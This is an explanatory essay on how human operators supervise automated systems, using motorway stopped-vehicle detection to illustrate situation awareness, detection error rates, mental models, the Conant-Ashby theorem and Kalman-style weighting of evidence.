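# Situation awareness and the internal task model in human supervision of automated systems

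## What does the supervisor of an automated system do?

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation roughly as a device performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. A person usually still tells the machine what to achieve, watches what it does and steps in when it goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. Pilots do it, as do power station staff and the operators who monitor motorways from road authorities' control rooms.

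Supervisors must judge whether the machine's reports match what is happening. Two ideas dominate research on how they do this. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening now and what will probably happen next. An internal task model is the more lasting knowledge behind that understanding: what the task is for, what causes what, and which action suits each situation. Both ideas are hard to understand without knowing the job, so this section first describes the job and the mistakes machines make in it.

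### A stopped vehicle on the motorway

*Stopped vehicle detection upgrades*, a page from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, describes what should happen when a car breaks down in a live lane. Radar units beside the carriageway detect the stopped vehicle and alert an operator in a control room. The operator can look at the place on camera, close lanes with the overhead signals and send a traffic officer.

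Closing a lane because of a false alert slows traffic needlessly, but ignoring a real car in the lane can kill someone, so the operator looks for evidence before deciding. According to PIARC's *Automatic Incident Detection (AID)*, guidance from the World Road Association, operators validate an automated detection with cameras and other sources, such as reports from police at the scene. If the evidence agrees with the alert, the operator accepts it. If the camera shows free-flowing traffic, the operator may reject the alert, and if the car is in a different lane from the one on the display, the operator may correct it. Sometimes the picture is too dark or foggy to show whether the alert is right, and the operator has to decide without that evidence.

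An empty lane on the camera is weaker evidence against the alert than it may seem, because most stops are short. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* gives durations for 1,089 stops that National Highways recorded during tests in 2023, and 76% of them lasted five minutes or less. An operator who is busy and checks the camera late may find nothing, even though the alert was correct when it came.

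### Supervisory control and the decision aid

The engineer Thomas Sheridan worked out what this sort of job consists of. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, began with the plain case of a person who works a machine by hand, reading displays and moving controls. He then put a computer between the two. The person now gives the computer subgoals, the computer tries to reach them automatically, and the person follows events with the computer's help. On his account the supervisor has six jobs:

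1. plan what the automation should do
2. teach it, that is, give it commands
3. monitor it while it carries them out
4. discover when it has failed or finished
5. intervene, by taking manual control or by reprogramming it
6. learn from the experience

In *Automation*, a short undated statement, Sheridan lists diagnosing problems as the supervisor's fourth job. Diagnosing a problem takes more than discovering it, since a person can notice that something is wrong without knowing what.

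The individual motorway operator mostly does the middle of Sheridan's list, which is monitoring, discovering and intervening. Engineers do much of the planning and teaching when they set the radar's sensitivity, as do managers when they write the procedure for a lane closure. James, Sharpe and Cornwell (2021) interviewed road authorities in England, Scotland, Austria and the Netherlands for *Response Current Practices*, and concluded that organisational factors such as procedures shape a control room's response more than anything else.

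The radar system is also a decision aid, a system that detects, classifies or recommends but leaves the final decision to a person. Sheridan used the term broadly enough to include a coach who shouts advice from the side of the track. In 1984 computerised decision aids were used mainly in work without much time pressure, such as medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting. Sheridan described plans to bring them into places like nuclear power plants, where a supervisor has to decide quickly and a mistake can hurt people. The operator in the motorway control room similarly supervises with a decision aid, taking advice from one automated system and giving orders to another, which switches the signs and signals.

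In Sheridan's diagrams, the operator and the decision aid share some measurements, but each can also receive some that the other lacks. On the motorway, the radar's raw returns go to the detection software, while the camera picture and the phone call from a passing driver go to the operator. This extra information gives the operator a chance of catching the aid's mistakes. A person who had only the software's data could check its reasoning but could never find out that the data were wrong. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, describes the same partial overlap as likely between people and AI systems, but treats it mainly as a hazard because their different sensors and ways of interpreting data can make their pictures of the situation diverge.

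### Four functions that a machine can take over

The word "automated" doesn't show how much of the work a system does and how much it leaves to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to varying degrees.

The first function is acquiring information, which on the motorway means scanning the road with radar. The second is analysing that information. The software works out from the radar returns that a moving object has stopped and that it is a vehicle in a traffic lane. This function produces the alert, which is a claim about the state of the road and contains no instruction. The third is selecting a decision, when someone chooses whether to close the lane, lower the speed limit or do nothing. The fourth is carrying out the decision, when the signals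 change and an officer sets off.

In the simple case, the machine performs the first two functions and the operator performs the third. They share the fourth, since the operator presses the button and the equipment does the rest. Real systems don't always divide the functions this way. According to TransportXtra's *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways ORR finds*, when the regulator examined stopped-vehicle detection in England in 2022, an alert automatically put a "Report of Obstruction" message on the signs upstream, whether or not the alert was true. The machine therefore performed all four functions for that one warning. The operator still decided whether to close the lane, but drivers could already see the warning by then.

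The functions a system automates determine what its supervisor sees. When it automates both the acquisition and analysis of information, the supervisor receives a conclusion without the steps that led to it. To check that conclusion, the supervisor needs separate information and time to examine it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

On any occasion a vehicle has either stopped or not, and the system has either raised an alert or not, so there are four possible results. A hit is an alert when a vehicle has stopped, a miss is a stopped vehicle without an alert, and a false alarm is an alert when no vehicle has stopped. The fourth result, no alert when no vehicle has stopped, is also correct but goes unnoticed.

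The table shows these four cells for two hypothetical detectors, A and B. Each checks the same stretch of road 1,000 times, and a vehicle has actually stopped there on 50 of those occasions.

| | Vehicle has stopped (50) | No vehicle has stopped (950) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit: A 12, B 48 | False alarm: A 2, B 38 |
| **No alert** | Miss: A 38, B 2 | Correct silence: A 948, B 912 |

Automation reliability is the share of cases in which the machine's output is correct. Detector A is correct 12 + 948 = 960 times and detector B is correct 48 + 912 = 960 times, so both are 96% reliable. But detector A misses 38 of the 50 stopped vehicles, while detector B misses only 2 and sends the operator to check an empty lane 38 times. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 95% reliable, because it would be correct in all 950 cases without a stopped vehicle.

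A and B could be the same device at two settings. Detection software usually measures the evidence that a vehicle has stopped and raises an alert when that evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. Designers of safety equipment tend to set it low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, which aims to miss as few critical events as possible and accepts alarms at the slightest deviation from normal. Most warning systems an operator meets will therefore be closer to B.

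The two kinds of error also differ in how easily the operator can detect them. A false alarm appears on the screen, where the operator can check it, but a miss shows nothing, so the operator has to be looking at the road already or hear of the vehicle from someone else. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that some researchers reserve the word "reliance" for the tendency to accept the absence of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. False alarms do their damage more slowly. James and colleagues warn that too many of them lead control-room staff to disengage from the technology and distrust it, after which staff may treat a true alert no better than a false one. It is less clear how many is too many. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds that included false alarms, whether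 the sounds were mostly right or often wrong, although several earlier simulator studies had found that behaviour depended on how reliable the warnings were.

Percentages for false alarms need care too, because people use different denominators. Detector B's 38 false alarms are 4% of the 950 occasions when nothing had happened, but 44% of the 86 alerts the operator received. The second figure is much closer to the operator's experience and is relevant to how much the operator should trust the next alert. The Office of Rail and Road uses this figure and calls it the false discovery rate. PIARC prefers to count false alarms per camera per day instead of using percentages, so a rate of 0.025 means one false alarm a day in a system of 40 cameras.

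Overall reliability is also hard to measure outside the laboratory. An experimenter can present exactly 1,000 trials, but time on a motorway isn't divided into trials, so nobody can say how many times in a day nothing happened and no alert came. If ten times as many of these empty moments were counted for detector B, with its 40 errors unchanged, its reliability would rise from 96% to 99.6% although the device is no better. This is a good reason to publish a pair of figures that leave out the empty moments, as the regulator does. In the 2024 tests, English stopped-vehicle detection found 86% of stopped vehicles, and 6% of its alerts were false.

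Even then, someone has to define "correct". Of the stopped vehicles the system found in 2024, it found 91% within 20 seconds. If only those count as correct, the detection rate falls from 86% to about 78%.

### Where a wrong output comes from

What the operator should do about an error often depends on its cause, which an error count doesn't show. A wrong output can come from bad sensor data, from good data attached to the wrong place or time, or from faulty reasoning about good data.

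Reflections from headlights, wet road surfaces and low sun can give a camera-based detector bad data, according to PIARC. Broken equipment also causes missed detections. Two English motorway stretches had detection rates of only 69% and 74% in 2024, which National Highways attributed to faults in individual pieces of equipment.

Accurate data can mislead a supervisor when it is matched to the wrong place or time. Camera-based detection software has to know which part of the road each part of the image shows, so PIARC is wary of cameras that operators can turn and zoom, unless they can be fixed at a known position. If a colleague turns such a camera and leaves it there, the area that the software treats as lane one may show a lorry parked in a lay-by. The image is sharp and the software is right that the lorry is stationary, but the alert for lane one is false. Sheridan pointed out that there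 is often a delay between the computer that the supervisor deals with and the computers out at the process, so a display can accurately show road conditions that have since changed. Camera position also matters when people check the data. In the English tests, some recorded stops could not be fully verified because the camera had been pointing the wrong way.

Faulty reasoning is a different problem, because the sensors may measure speed and density correctly while the system draws the wrong conclusion. A report for CEDR, the association of European road directors, describes systems that use sensors at wide intervals along the road to infer a stoppage from its effects on traffic, rather than observing the stopped vehicle. A queue that forms every Friday at five can resemble the queue behind a breakdown, and PIARC says that an algorithm looking for unusual queues has to allow for the time of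 day, the day of the week and holidays. These systems also need a minimum flow of traffic, so they can miss a car stopped in the lane at three in the morning, when there are too few others around it to produce a measurable effect.

The boundaries between these causes are not always sharp. A reflection that a better filter would have removed could count as bad data or bad processing, and an engineer and an operator might well classify it differently. But the cause makes a large practical difference to the operator. Suppose the system raises an alert for lane one, and the camera shows lane one empty. If sunlight on a wet road set off the detector, the operator can dismiss the alert. If the system has the location wrong, a car may be stopped in a live lane somewhere else, and dismissing the alert would leave its driver without help. If the software mistook an ordinary queue for a breakdown,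 no car needs rescuing, but there may be slow traffic that approaching drivers need to know about. If the car has driven off, the alert was correct when it was raised. The camera picture is the same in all four cases, so the operator needs other information to tell them apart.

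## What is situation awareness?

The phrase "situation awareness" comes from military flying, possibly from as early as the First World War. *State-of-Science*, a review of the concept in individuals, teams and systems, reports that researchers hardly used the phrase until the late 1980s, when its use rose steeply. Much of the later research builds on or criticizes the work of Mica Endsley, an American specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. She set out her model in 1995.

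### Endsley's three levels

Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving the things around you within some span of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. She calls these levels 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a lorry breaks down in lane one of a motorway, 300 metres before an exit.

Perception means noticing that a lorry is standing still in lane one, that its hazard lights are flashing and that the cars behind it are braking. If leaves block part of the camera's view, the operator may see only the braking cars. An operator looking at another screen may miss all of this. In both cases perception has failed at level 1, and the operator does not know the lorry is there.

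Comprehension is working out what those facts mean for the job. Drivers need lane one to reach the exit, so the lorry is blocking both a traffic lane and the way off the motorway. An operator can see the lorry clearly and still misunderstand the situation. Lorries often queue in lane one at a busy exit, and an operator who mistakes this one for the tail of a queue will leave it alone.

At level 3, the operator expects that within about ten minutes the queue will reach back round a bend, where drivers will meet it at full speed. Someone who understands the blockage but doesn't foresee the queue may switch on only the nearest warning sign, which the queue will soon extend past. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept and singles out this level as important and challenging.

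The levels don't run in a strict order, because a mistake in comprehension can cause a failure of perception. Endsley uses "situation awareness" for the state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of reaching it. Each affects the other, since what operators already believe influences where they look next. An operator who has decided that the lorry is part of a queue has little reason to zoom in on it, and so may not notice the hazard lights.

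Endsley also excluded rules, procedures and checklists from situation awareness because, however much they matter to a decision, they are "fairly static knowledge sources" (quoted in Jones, Beach and colleagues, 2021, *Construction of Shared Situational Awareness in Traffic Management*). By that rule, knowledge of how fast queues usually grow at this exit is part of the operator's internal task model rather than situation awareness. The model helps the operator expect a queue round the bend after seeing a stationary lorry.

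### Attention, workload, decisions and results

Situation awareness is easy to confuse with attention, which usually accompanies it. An operator can stare at the right camera without realising that a lorry has broken down, while a colleague looking elsewhere knows it from a radio call. Recording where people look therefore gives only indirect evidence of what they know.

Workload is how much the job demands of a person at a given moment. High workload can damage awareness because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Awareness can also suffer when workload is low, because people are poor at watching for rare events. Two operators with the same workload can still differ in how much they know about the road.

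Wickens also separates awareness from decision, choice and action. An operator with good awareness can still make a bad decision. For example, an operator might see the lorry, understand that it is blocking lane one and expect a queue, but leave the lane open in the hope that the driver will restart the engine before anyone complains about delays. Another operator might make a good decision despite misreading the camera and wrongly believing that the lorry is 300 metres past the exit. The procedure for any stopped lorry is to lower the speed limit along the whole stretch, so following it protects the lorry just as well.

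The final result also depends on factors outside the operator's control. In the traffic centre that Jones and colleagues studied, operators had to ask other people to do most things. An operator could understand the situation correctly and make a sensible request, but there could still be a long jam if no tow truck was free. The researchers concluded that it is difficult to judge operators' awareness by whether they achieved their objectives.

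### How traffic operators use the term

Jones and colleagues watched operators in the traffic management centre of a large American city in April and May 2019. Four of the researchers each spent about four hours a week there. They also interviewed seven operators, the centre's manager and three other employees of the city's transport department. The operators, usually two at a time, faced a wall of 36 live video streams and could call up about 250 cameras. The operators also listened to the emergency services' radio and read a partly censored feed of police and fire dispatches.

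The researchers chose to study situation awareness partly because the operators kept using the term "situational awareness". Operators used it to describe a standard they aimed for, in which everything comes together and they are managing the traffic well. The researchers found two senses in the term. One is a constant readiness to notice things, which an operator needs even when the road is quiet. The other is a good grasp of one particular event. Endsley's levels fit the second sense better than the first, since an operator can be alert for hours with no "situation" to perceive.

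The operators had to use judgement to decide what counted as a situation. The official rule was to act when something blocked a lane on an important road within the city's jurisdiction. Yet the researchers once found the operators absorbed in a car fire in a parking lot, where it was blocking nobody. They were watching partly because the fire was dramatic, but it was also likely to become a traffic problem, because the fire department would probably respond and its protocol was to take over at least one lane. Anticipating this is projection in Endsley's sense, and it depended on knowing how the fire department works as well as on seeing the fire.

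Operators also had to know how far to trust their sources. When leaves hid part of a road, they could sometimes infer a blockage from how traffic moved on either side. When the dispatch feed gave a confusing location, they looked it up on Google Maps, which was not one of their prescribed tools. Jones and colleagues conclude that operators need a working sense of what their tools can show before they can perceive effectively, and that they keep developing this sense as cameras change. This conclusion fits poorly with Endsley's model, which starts at perception and puts lasting knowledge outside awareness. Endsley can reasonably reply that such knowledge supports awareness without being part of it, but anyone who wants to improve operators' awareness will have to work on both.

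### Three accounts of one mistake

During the study, an operator whom the researchers call Harun was handling several incidents at once with a senior colleague, Todd. A caller gave conflicting information about where one of the incidents was. Harun first wondered whether Todd had sent out a wrong message, but Harun himself had made the mistake. On the public travel map, he had entered the location of the camera they were watching through instead of the intersection where the incident was happening. The two locations can easily differ because the best view of an incident often comes from a camera a block or two away.

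On Endsley's account, how we classify Harun's error depends on what he believed. If he thought the incident was at the camera's location, he saw the scene correctly but misunderstood where it was, which is a failure of comprehension. If he knew the right intersection but typed the wrong one, his awareness was fine and he made a slip in carrying out the task. Jones and colleagues don't report which happened, but it affects the remedy. Clearer location labels on the video would help with the first problem, while a confirmation step on the map would help more with the second.

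Kip Smith and Peter Hancock proposed a different account, also in 1995. They defined situation awareness as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness", aimed at learning about a changing environment and acting within it. Awareness in this sense consists of looking, acting, noticing the effect and adjusting, so a list of what Harun believed at one instant would leave out most of it. The important question becomes how he kept track of what was happening on the street. For a few minutes he didn't check the camera's position against the incident's. Then the call came, he traced the error, and he and Todd began calling out and verifying each piece of information. On Smith and Hancock's view, that recovery is as much a part of his awareness as the mistake.

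In the third account, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues treat awareness as a property of people and equipment working together, rather than of any individual. They call it distributed situation awareness. Jones and colleagues quote a road-safety review that applies the idea to a level crossing. No driver, train driver or sign has enough information to make the crossing safe, but each has a compatible part, and the crossing works when exchanges between them, which the review calls transactions, connect the parts. In the control room, the transaction between Harun and the map passed on a wrong location, and the phone call corrected it. An investigator taking this view would ask why the map accepted a location that nobody had checked against another source, and why a caller found the problem before the control room did.

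Endsley's account also covers teams, which she describes as people with a common goal and separate, interdependent roles, who need to share awareness only where their goals overlap. It differs from the distributed account on whether anything except a person can have awareness. Calling a map "aware" of an intersection seems to stretch the word, since a map can hold a location but can't notice that the location is wrong. Still, the distributed account better explains how one person's error reached the public. Endsley's is more practical for studying supervisors, because a researcher can ask a person where the incident is and mark the answer right or wrong.

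### Does "lost awareness" explain an error?

In 2006 the crew of a regional airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. American investigators used the phrase "loss of situation awareness" in explaining the accident. The phrase may tell us little about the cause, because a crew that takes off from the wrong runway obviously doesn't realise which runway it is on.

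As the concept of situation awareness was becoming popular, Flach (1995) warned in *Situation Awareness* that using it to explain errors is circular. The operator's wrong response is attributed to lost awareness, but that response is the only evidence that awareness was lost. Flach still thought the term was useful as a description of something that needs explaining, which could lead researchers to study how a system's design affects performance. He called it a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" when used as a causal explanation.

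Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the criticism to what they called folk models, which are common-sense ideas that pass for scientific ones. Using complacency about automation as their main example, they argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they can't be proved wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommended paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

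In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) later added a moral complaint. He argued that researchers can't excuse themselves by calling the concept a mere measurement tool, because courts and inquests now accuse practitioners of losing situation awareness. In *Situation awareness*, their introduction to the journal debate that included his article, Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) summarise his worry as one about a culture that blames the individual and ignores deficiencies in the system.

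Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the general charge in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments on situation awareness, workload and trust in automation, and argued that researchers can define and measure situation awareness separately from attention, memory, decisions and performance. They also said that a measure of awareness can fail, because it may turn out to predict nothing. Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, argued that the criticisms of her own model rest on misreadings of it. In the journal debate she also denied that the concept implies blaming the operator and said that it helps designers find out what to improve. Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, said that they would agree completely with Dekker if awareness were a part that breaks inside one person,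 but they argued that the system loses awareness.

Endsley's levels at least partly answer Dekker and Hollnagel's first criticism. "The operator didn't see the lorry" and "the operator mistook the lorry for a queue" are more specific than "the operator lost awareness", and they require different remedies. But an investigator still needs a way to tell which is true without working backwards from the error.

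Awareness can be measured independently of performance. Suppose 40 operators each handle a simulated breakdown. Before any of them acts, the experimenter pauses the task, hides the screens and asks which lane the lorry is in. Thirty answer correctly and ten don't. The task then resumes, and 27 of the 30 close the correct lane, but only four of the ten do. The answers provide evidence about awareness and the closures provide evidence about performance, so neither defines the other. The result could also have contradicted the theory. If nine of the ten had closed the correct lane, both groups would have succeeded 90% of the time, and knowing the lane would not have predicted success.

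This removes the logical circularity, but it doesn't prove that awareness caused the better closures. Perhaps the 30 were more experienced, and experience helped them both to answer and to act. To get better evidence of a cause, the experimenter would have to change something, such as the labels on the video, for a random half of the operators and see whether answers and closures both improved. Such an experiment would be close to the research on design and performance that Flach wanted.

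Circularity can also return through the statistics. Endsley pooled the results of studies that had measured awareness and found that the measures correlated strongly with performance or predicted it. However, she included only statistically significant positive correlations, on the ground that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance. This excluded measures that failed to predict performance, so the rest were bound to look good. An analysis without this selection found smaller average effects. The main defence against the folk-model charge was that the measures could fail to predict performance, so leaving out the failures seriously weakens that evidence. The pooled figure exaggerates how well the measures predict performance, though this doesn't show that awareness is unrelated to performance.

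After a real accident, investigators usually have no answer recorded beforehand. They may have other evidence, such as what people said at the time or which screen they had open, that can sometimes establish what an operator believed. Without such evidence, they should not list "lost awareness" as a cause. In Harun's case, the phrase would add nothing to the statement that he entered the camera's location. His mistake is much easier to understand once we know that the best camera is often a block or two away from the incident.

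### Awareness of the task, the machine and the joint work

The discussion so far has been about awareness of the road, but an operator who works with a machine also has to keep track of the machine. For work with AI systems, Endsley divides situation awareness into awareness of the task, the AI system, and the work that the operator and the system do together.

In the lorry example, awareness of the task meant knowing where the lorry was, what it blocked and how the queue would grow. Awareness of the machine means knowing the detector's current state, including whether the radar unit on this stretch is working, how well the software is handling today's conditions and what it will do next. An operator can know the visible road very well and still lack this awareness. If a radar unit has broken down and the operator doesn't know it, the absence of alerts will look like evidence of a clear road.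 Awareness of the machine also differs from lasting knowledge of how radar works and when it tends to fail, which an operator can have without knowing that a particular unit went down this morning.

Awareness of the joint work means knowing who is doing what. Suppose an alert has automatically put a warning on the signs, and a recovery truck has since taken the lorry away. The operator assumes that the system will clear the warning, but the system will do so only after the operator closes the incident. The operator may be right that the lane is clear and the detector is working, and still leave a false warning up for an hour.

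People in a control room talk to find out what their colleagues are watching and what they have done. Todd, coming back from a meeting, looked at Harun's desk and said, "I thought we were looking at the same cameras?" Later Harun asked whether Todd had called the maintenance department about one of the incidents. Todd hadn't, so Harun offered to do it. An operator who works with a detector also needs to know what it has done and what remains for the operator to do, but may have no quick way to find out unless the display shows it.

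## What is an internal task model, and how is it used to check a machine?

An operator who sees a stationary lorry and expects a queue round the bend is using knowledge that isn't on any screen. Psychologists call such knowledge a mental model, and the internal task model is the operator's mental model of the job.

### Craik's small-scale model and Conant and Ashby's theorem

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) gave an early and influential account of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation*. He proposed that thought works by imitating the world. A person translates an outside event into symbols such as words or numbers, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into outside events. An engineer can therefore find out that a bridge would collapse without sending a train over it.

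A model in this sense only has to imitate how the parts of a process relate to each other, and need not look like the process. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations to give the height of the tide. Craik expected every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates. He also warned that a symbol can mislead if it stands for two different kinds of thing. A control-room icon that marks both broken-down cars and the tails of queues has this fault, because the operator can't tell from it what the road will look like in ten minutes.

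*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claims to prove that successful control requires a model. Later writers cite this theorem as a reason to believe that operators have mental models, so it matters how much the theorem proves.

In the theorem, a system is in some state *s*, each state has a fixed probability, and a regulator responds with an action *r*. The state and the action determine an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator takes one fixed action in each state, so that *r* = h(*s*) for some mapping h.

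To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the action whose outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them and do equally well.

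Conant and Ashby call the remaining rule a model because the regulator's actions correspond to the system's states. Craik meant much more by the word. A card that reads "lane one blocked: close lane one" satisfies the theorem, but nobody could use it to predict a queue. The mapping can also lose most of the detail about the system by assigning the same action to many states. Conant and Ashby point out that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be optimal without being a model. Their measure, entropy, is lowest when the outcome is always the same, even if it is bad, so a regulator that caused a collision every time would have a perfect entropy of zero.

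The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a good operator has a small-scale model in the head, though Conant and Ashby thought it founded a "theoretical neurology". It also doesn't show whether teaching operators a better model would make them better supervisors.

Conant and Ashby's paper is more helpful on when to act. A cow's brain triggers heat production when its blood temperature falls, but nerves in the skin can detect cold air and trigger the response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call the first kind of regulation error-controlled and the second cause-controlled, and they show that only cause-controlled regulation can in principle be perfect. Similarly, a motorway operator who lowers the speed limit on seeing a stopped lorry is acting on the cause, while one who waits for a queue is acting on the error. To act on the cause, the operator has to know that a stopped lorry can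 lead to a queue.

### What operators' models are like

By the 1980s many researchers used the phrase "mental model" but few defined it. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, worried that research would show only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They defined mental models by function, as whatever enables people to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admitted that this definition doesn't completely separate mental models from knowledge in general.

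People can have several models of one system. Rouse and Morris describe a scheme by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, in which models range from a system's physical form, through how it functions, to its purpose. A technician may think of a roadside radar unit as a box on a post that gets dirty, while an operator thinks of it as a source of warnings about breakdowns. Both are right, but the technician's model is more useful for explaining why the alerts stopped.

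The mental models people actually hold are often messy. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, whichever calculator they had. One type needed two presses to empty all its registers, but the others needed no clearing. Norman thought the habit sensible, because one rule worked on every machine and nobody had to remember the differences. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that their ability to "run" a model in their heads is severely limited. He also distinguished the user's mental model from the conceptual model that a designer or teacher invents to explain the device. Operators who have read an accurate training manual may therefore still have an inaccurate mental model.

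Neville Moray gave operators' models a more exact form in *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (1990). He treated the model as a lattice, roughly a network of items ordered by the relation "is caused by". In an operator's lattice, a queue might be caused by a blocked lane, which is caused by a breakdown. The lattice simplifies the real system, and errors arise when its links differ from the real ones or when it isn't updated after the system changes. If a new junction starts to cause evening queues, an operator who links queues only to breakdowns will search for a breakdown when there is none.

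The evidence for such structures is weak. *New Methods for Modeling Human-Machine Interaction*, the summary of a later symposium at which Moray and Conant both spoke, acknowledges that there was little empirical evidence of how people's models are structured or how they influence performance. There is better evidence that a model can help. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair asked people to work out the procedures for operating a device. People who had learned how the device worked inferred the procedures in almost the minimum time. The others also found correct procedures, but by trial and error and with much more effort. The benefit depended on whether people could infer the steps directly and simply from the model, so teaching a motorway operator the physics of radar may not help much.

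### Three models that can fail separately

An operator supervising a detector needs a model of the automation as well as a model of the road. The model of the automation is lasting knowledge of how the machine works, what data it uses and when it fails. The operator combines this knowledge with current information to build a situation model, a momentary picture of the present case. Researchers try to measure this picture when they measure situation awareness. Teichmann, Kaugerand and colleagues (2025), in *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, note that errors in lasting models can lead to poor awareness of the current situation.

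Suppose a car has stopped in lane two at three in the morning. The detector on this stretch infers breakdowns from their effects on traffic, and there is too little traffic for it to raise an alert. A passing driver phones the control room.

If only the model of the automation is wrong, the operator finds the car on camera and closes the lane, but believes that the detector would soon have found it anyway. Nothing goes wrong that night. The following night another car stops and nobody phones. The operator takes the lack of an alarm as a sign that the road is clear, so the situation model is now wrong too.

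An operator can understand both the job and the detector and still have a wrong situation model. For example, a colleague has turned the camera towards another stretch, so the operator sees an empty lane and concludes that the car has gone. If only the task model is wrong, the operator sees the car and knows why the detector missed it, but leaves the lane open because they think a stopped car is harmless when traffic is light. A clearer camera label would help the first operator but not the second.

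Knowledge of a machine also has to include its failures. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes how a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators led Gary Klein and his colleagues to expand their definition of a mental model. They had defined it as an understanding of how something works, and they added how it fails and how people work around the failures.

Knowing a machine well may not improve how people use it. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested 40 drivers in a simulator with partly automated driving. An interface that indicated the limits of the automation improved the drivers' knowledge of it, but not necessarily their driving. To take over in time, a driver also has to notice what state the automation is in.

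### Checking an alert step by step

An operator can use these models to check a machine by asking what the road should look like if the machine is right. The procedure below is reconstructed from the theory and does not come from a control-room manual. Suppose an alert reports a stopped vehicle in lane two of the northbound carriageway, two kilometres before a junction.

The operator first does a congruence check, confirming that all the information on the screens concerns the same place, time and object. For example, the operator checks that the camera picture is live and shows the northbound carriageway at that distance from the junction. If it shows another place, an empty lane is not evidence against the alert.

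The operator then predicts what should be visible if the alert is right. A car standing in lane two should make drivers behind it brake and change lanes. The operator should also consider what would be visible if the alert were false. Heavy rush-hour traffic would be there in either case, so it doesn't show whether the alert is right. Looking at the situation before seeing the machine's answer probably helps. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports an experiment in which people who had first seen the conditions were less likely to follow an AI system's wrong recommendations, though they still accepted many of them.

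The operator then compares the prediction with what is happening on the road. Suppose lane two is empty at the reported place, but drivers further back are braking and changing lanes. The prediction was only partly correct, so the operator has to explain the mismatch.

The cause may be in the world, the sensor or the algorithm, and each would leave different evidence. If the driver has pulled away, a recording should show the car and the slow traffic should soon clear. If the sensor picked up a reflection, drivers would have no reason to brake. If the algorithm assigned a real car to the wrong place, the car should be visible nearby. In this case the braking counts against a reflection, so the operator should play back the recording and move the camera along the road. An operator who doesn't know that the detector can get locations wrong may never think to move the camera.

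Finally, the operator acts. The operator can't always wait until the explanation is certain, because a car may be standing in fast traffic. Lowering the speed limit delays drivers a little and is easy to reverse, so it makes sense to do that while still looking. What the operator then sees becomes part of the situation model, and the next check starts from there.

### How far should the operator change the estimate?

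When a prediction and an observation differ, the operator has to decide how much weight to give each. Engineers have a standard formula for this:

**new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)**

The operator's model gives a prediction before new information arrives, and the instrument then shows the observation. The surprise is the difference between the two, and the gain, K, sets how much of it the operator accepts. The operator ignores the observation if K is 0 and adopts it completely if K is 1.

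In the simplest form of the Kalman filter, the best-known method of this kind, K depends on how uncertain the two figures are:

**K = variance of the prediction ÷ (variance of the prediction + variance of the observation)**

Variance here is the average squared error. Suppose the operator expects a queue of 600 metres and a sensor shows 1,000 metres. The operator's predictions are typically wrong by 100 metres and the sensor's readings by 200, so the variances are 10,000 and 40,000. K is then 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 40,000) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 600 + 0.2 × (1,000 − 600) = 680 metres. If a clear camera view showed the same 1,000 metres with a typical error of 50 metres, K would be 0.8 and the new estimate would be 920 metres.

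The formula assumes that both figures describe the same queue and that their errors are ordinary random ones. If the sensor showed 5,000 metres, the formula with K at 0.2 would give 1,480 metres, which is far from both the prediction and the reading. Such a large gap between the prediction and the reading probably means that the sensor is broken or that the figures refer to different places. The operator should look for the cause instead of averaging.

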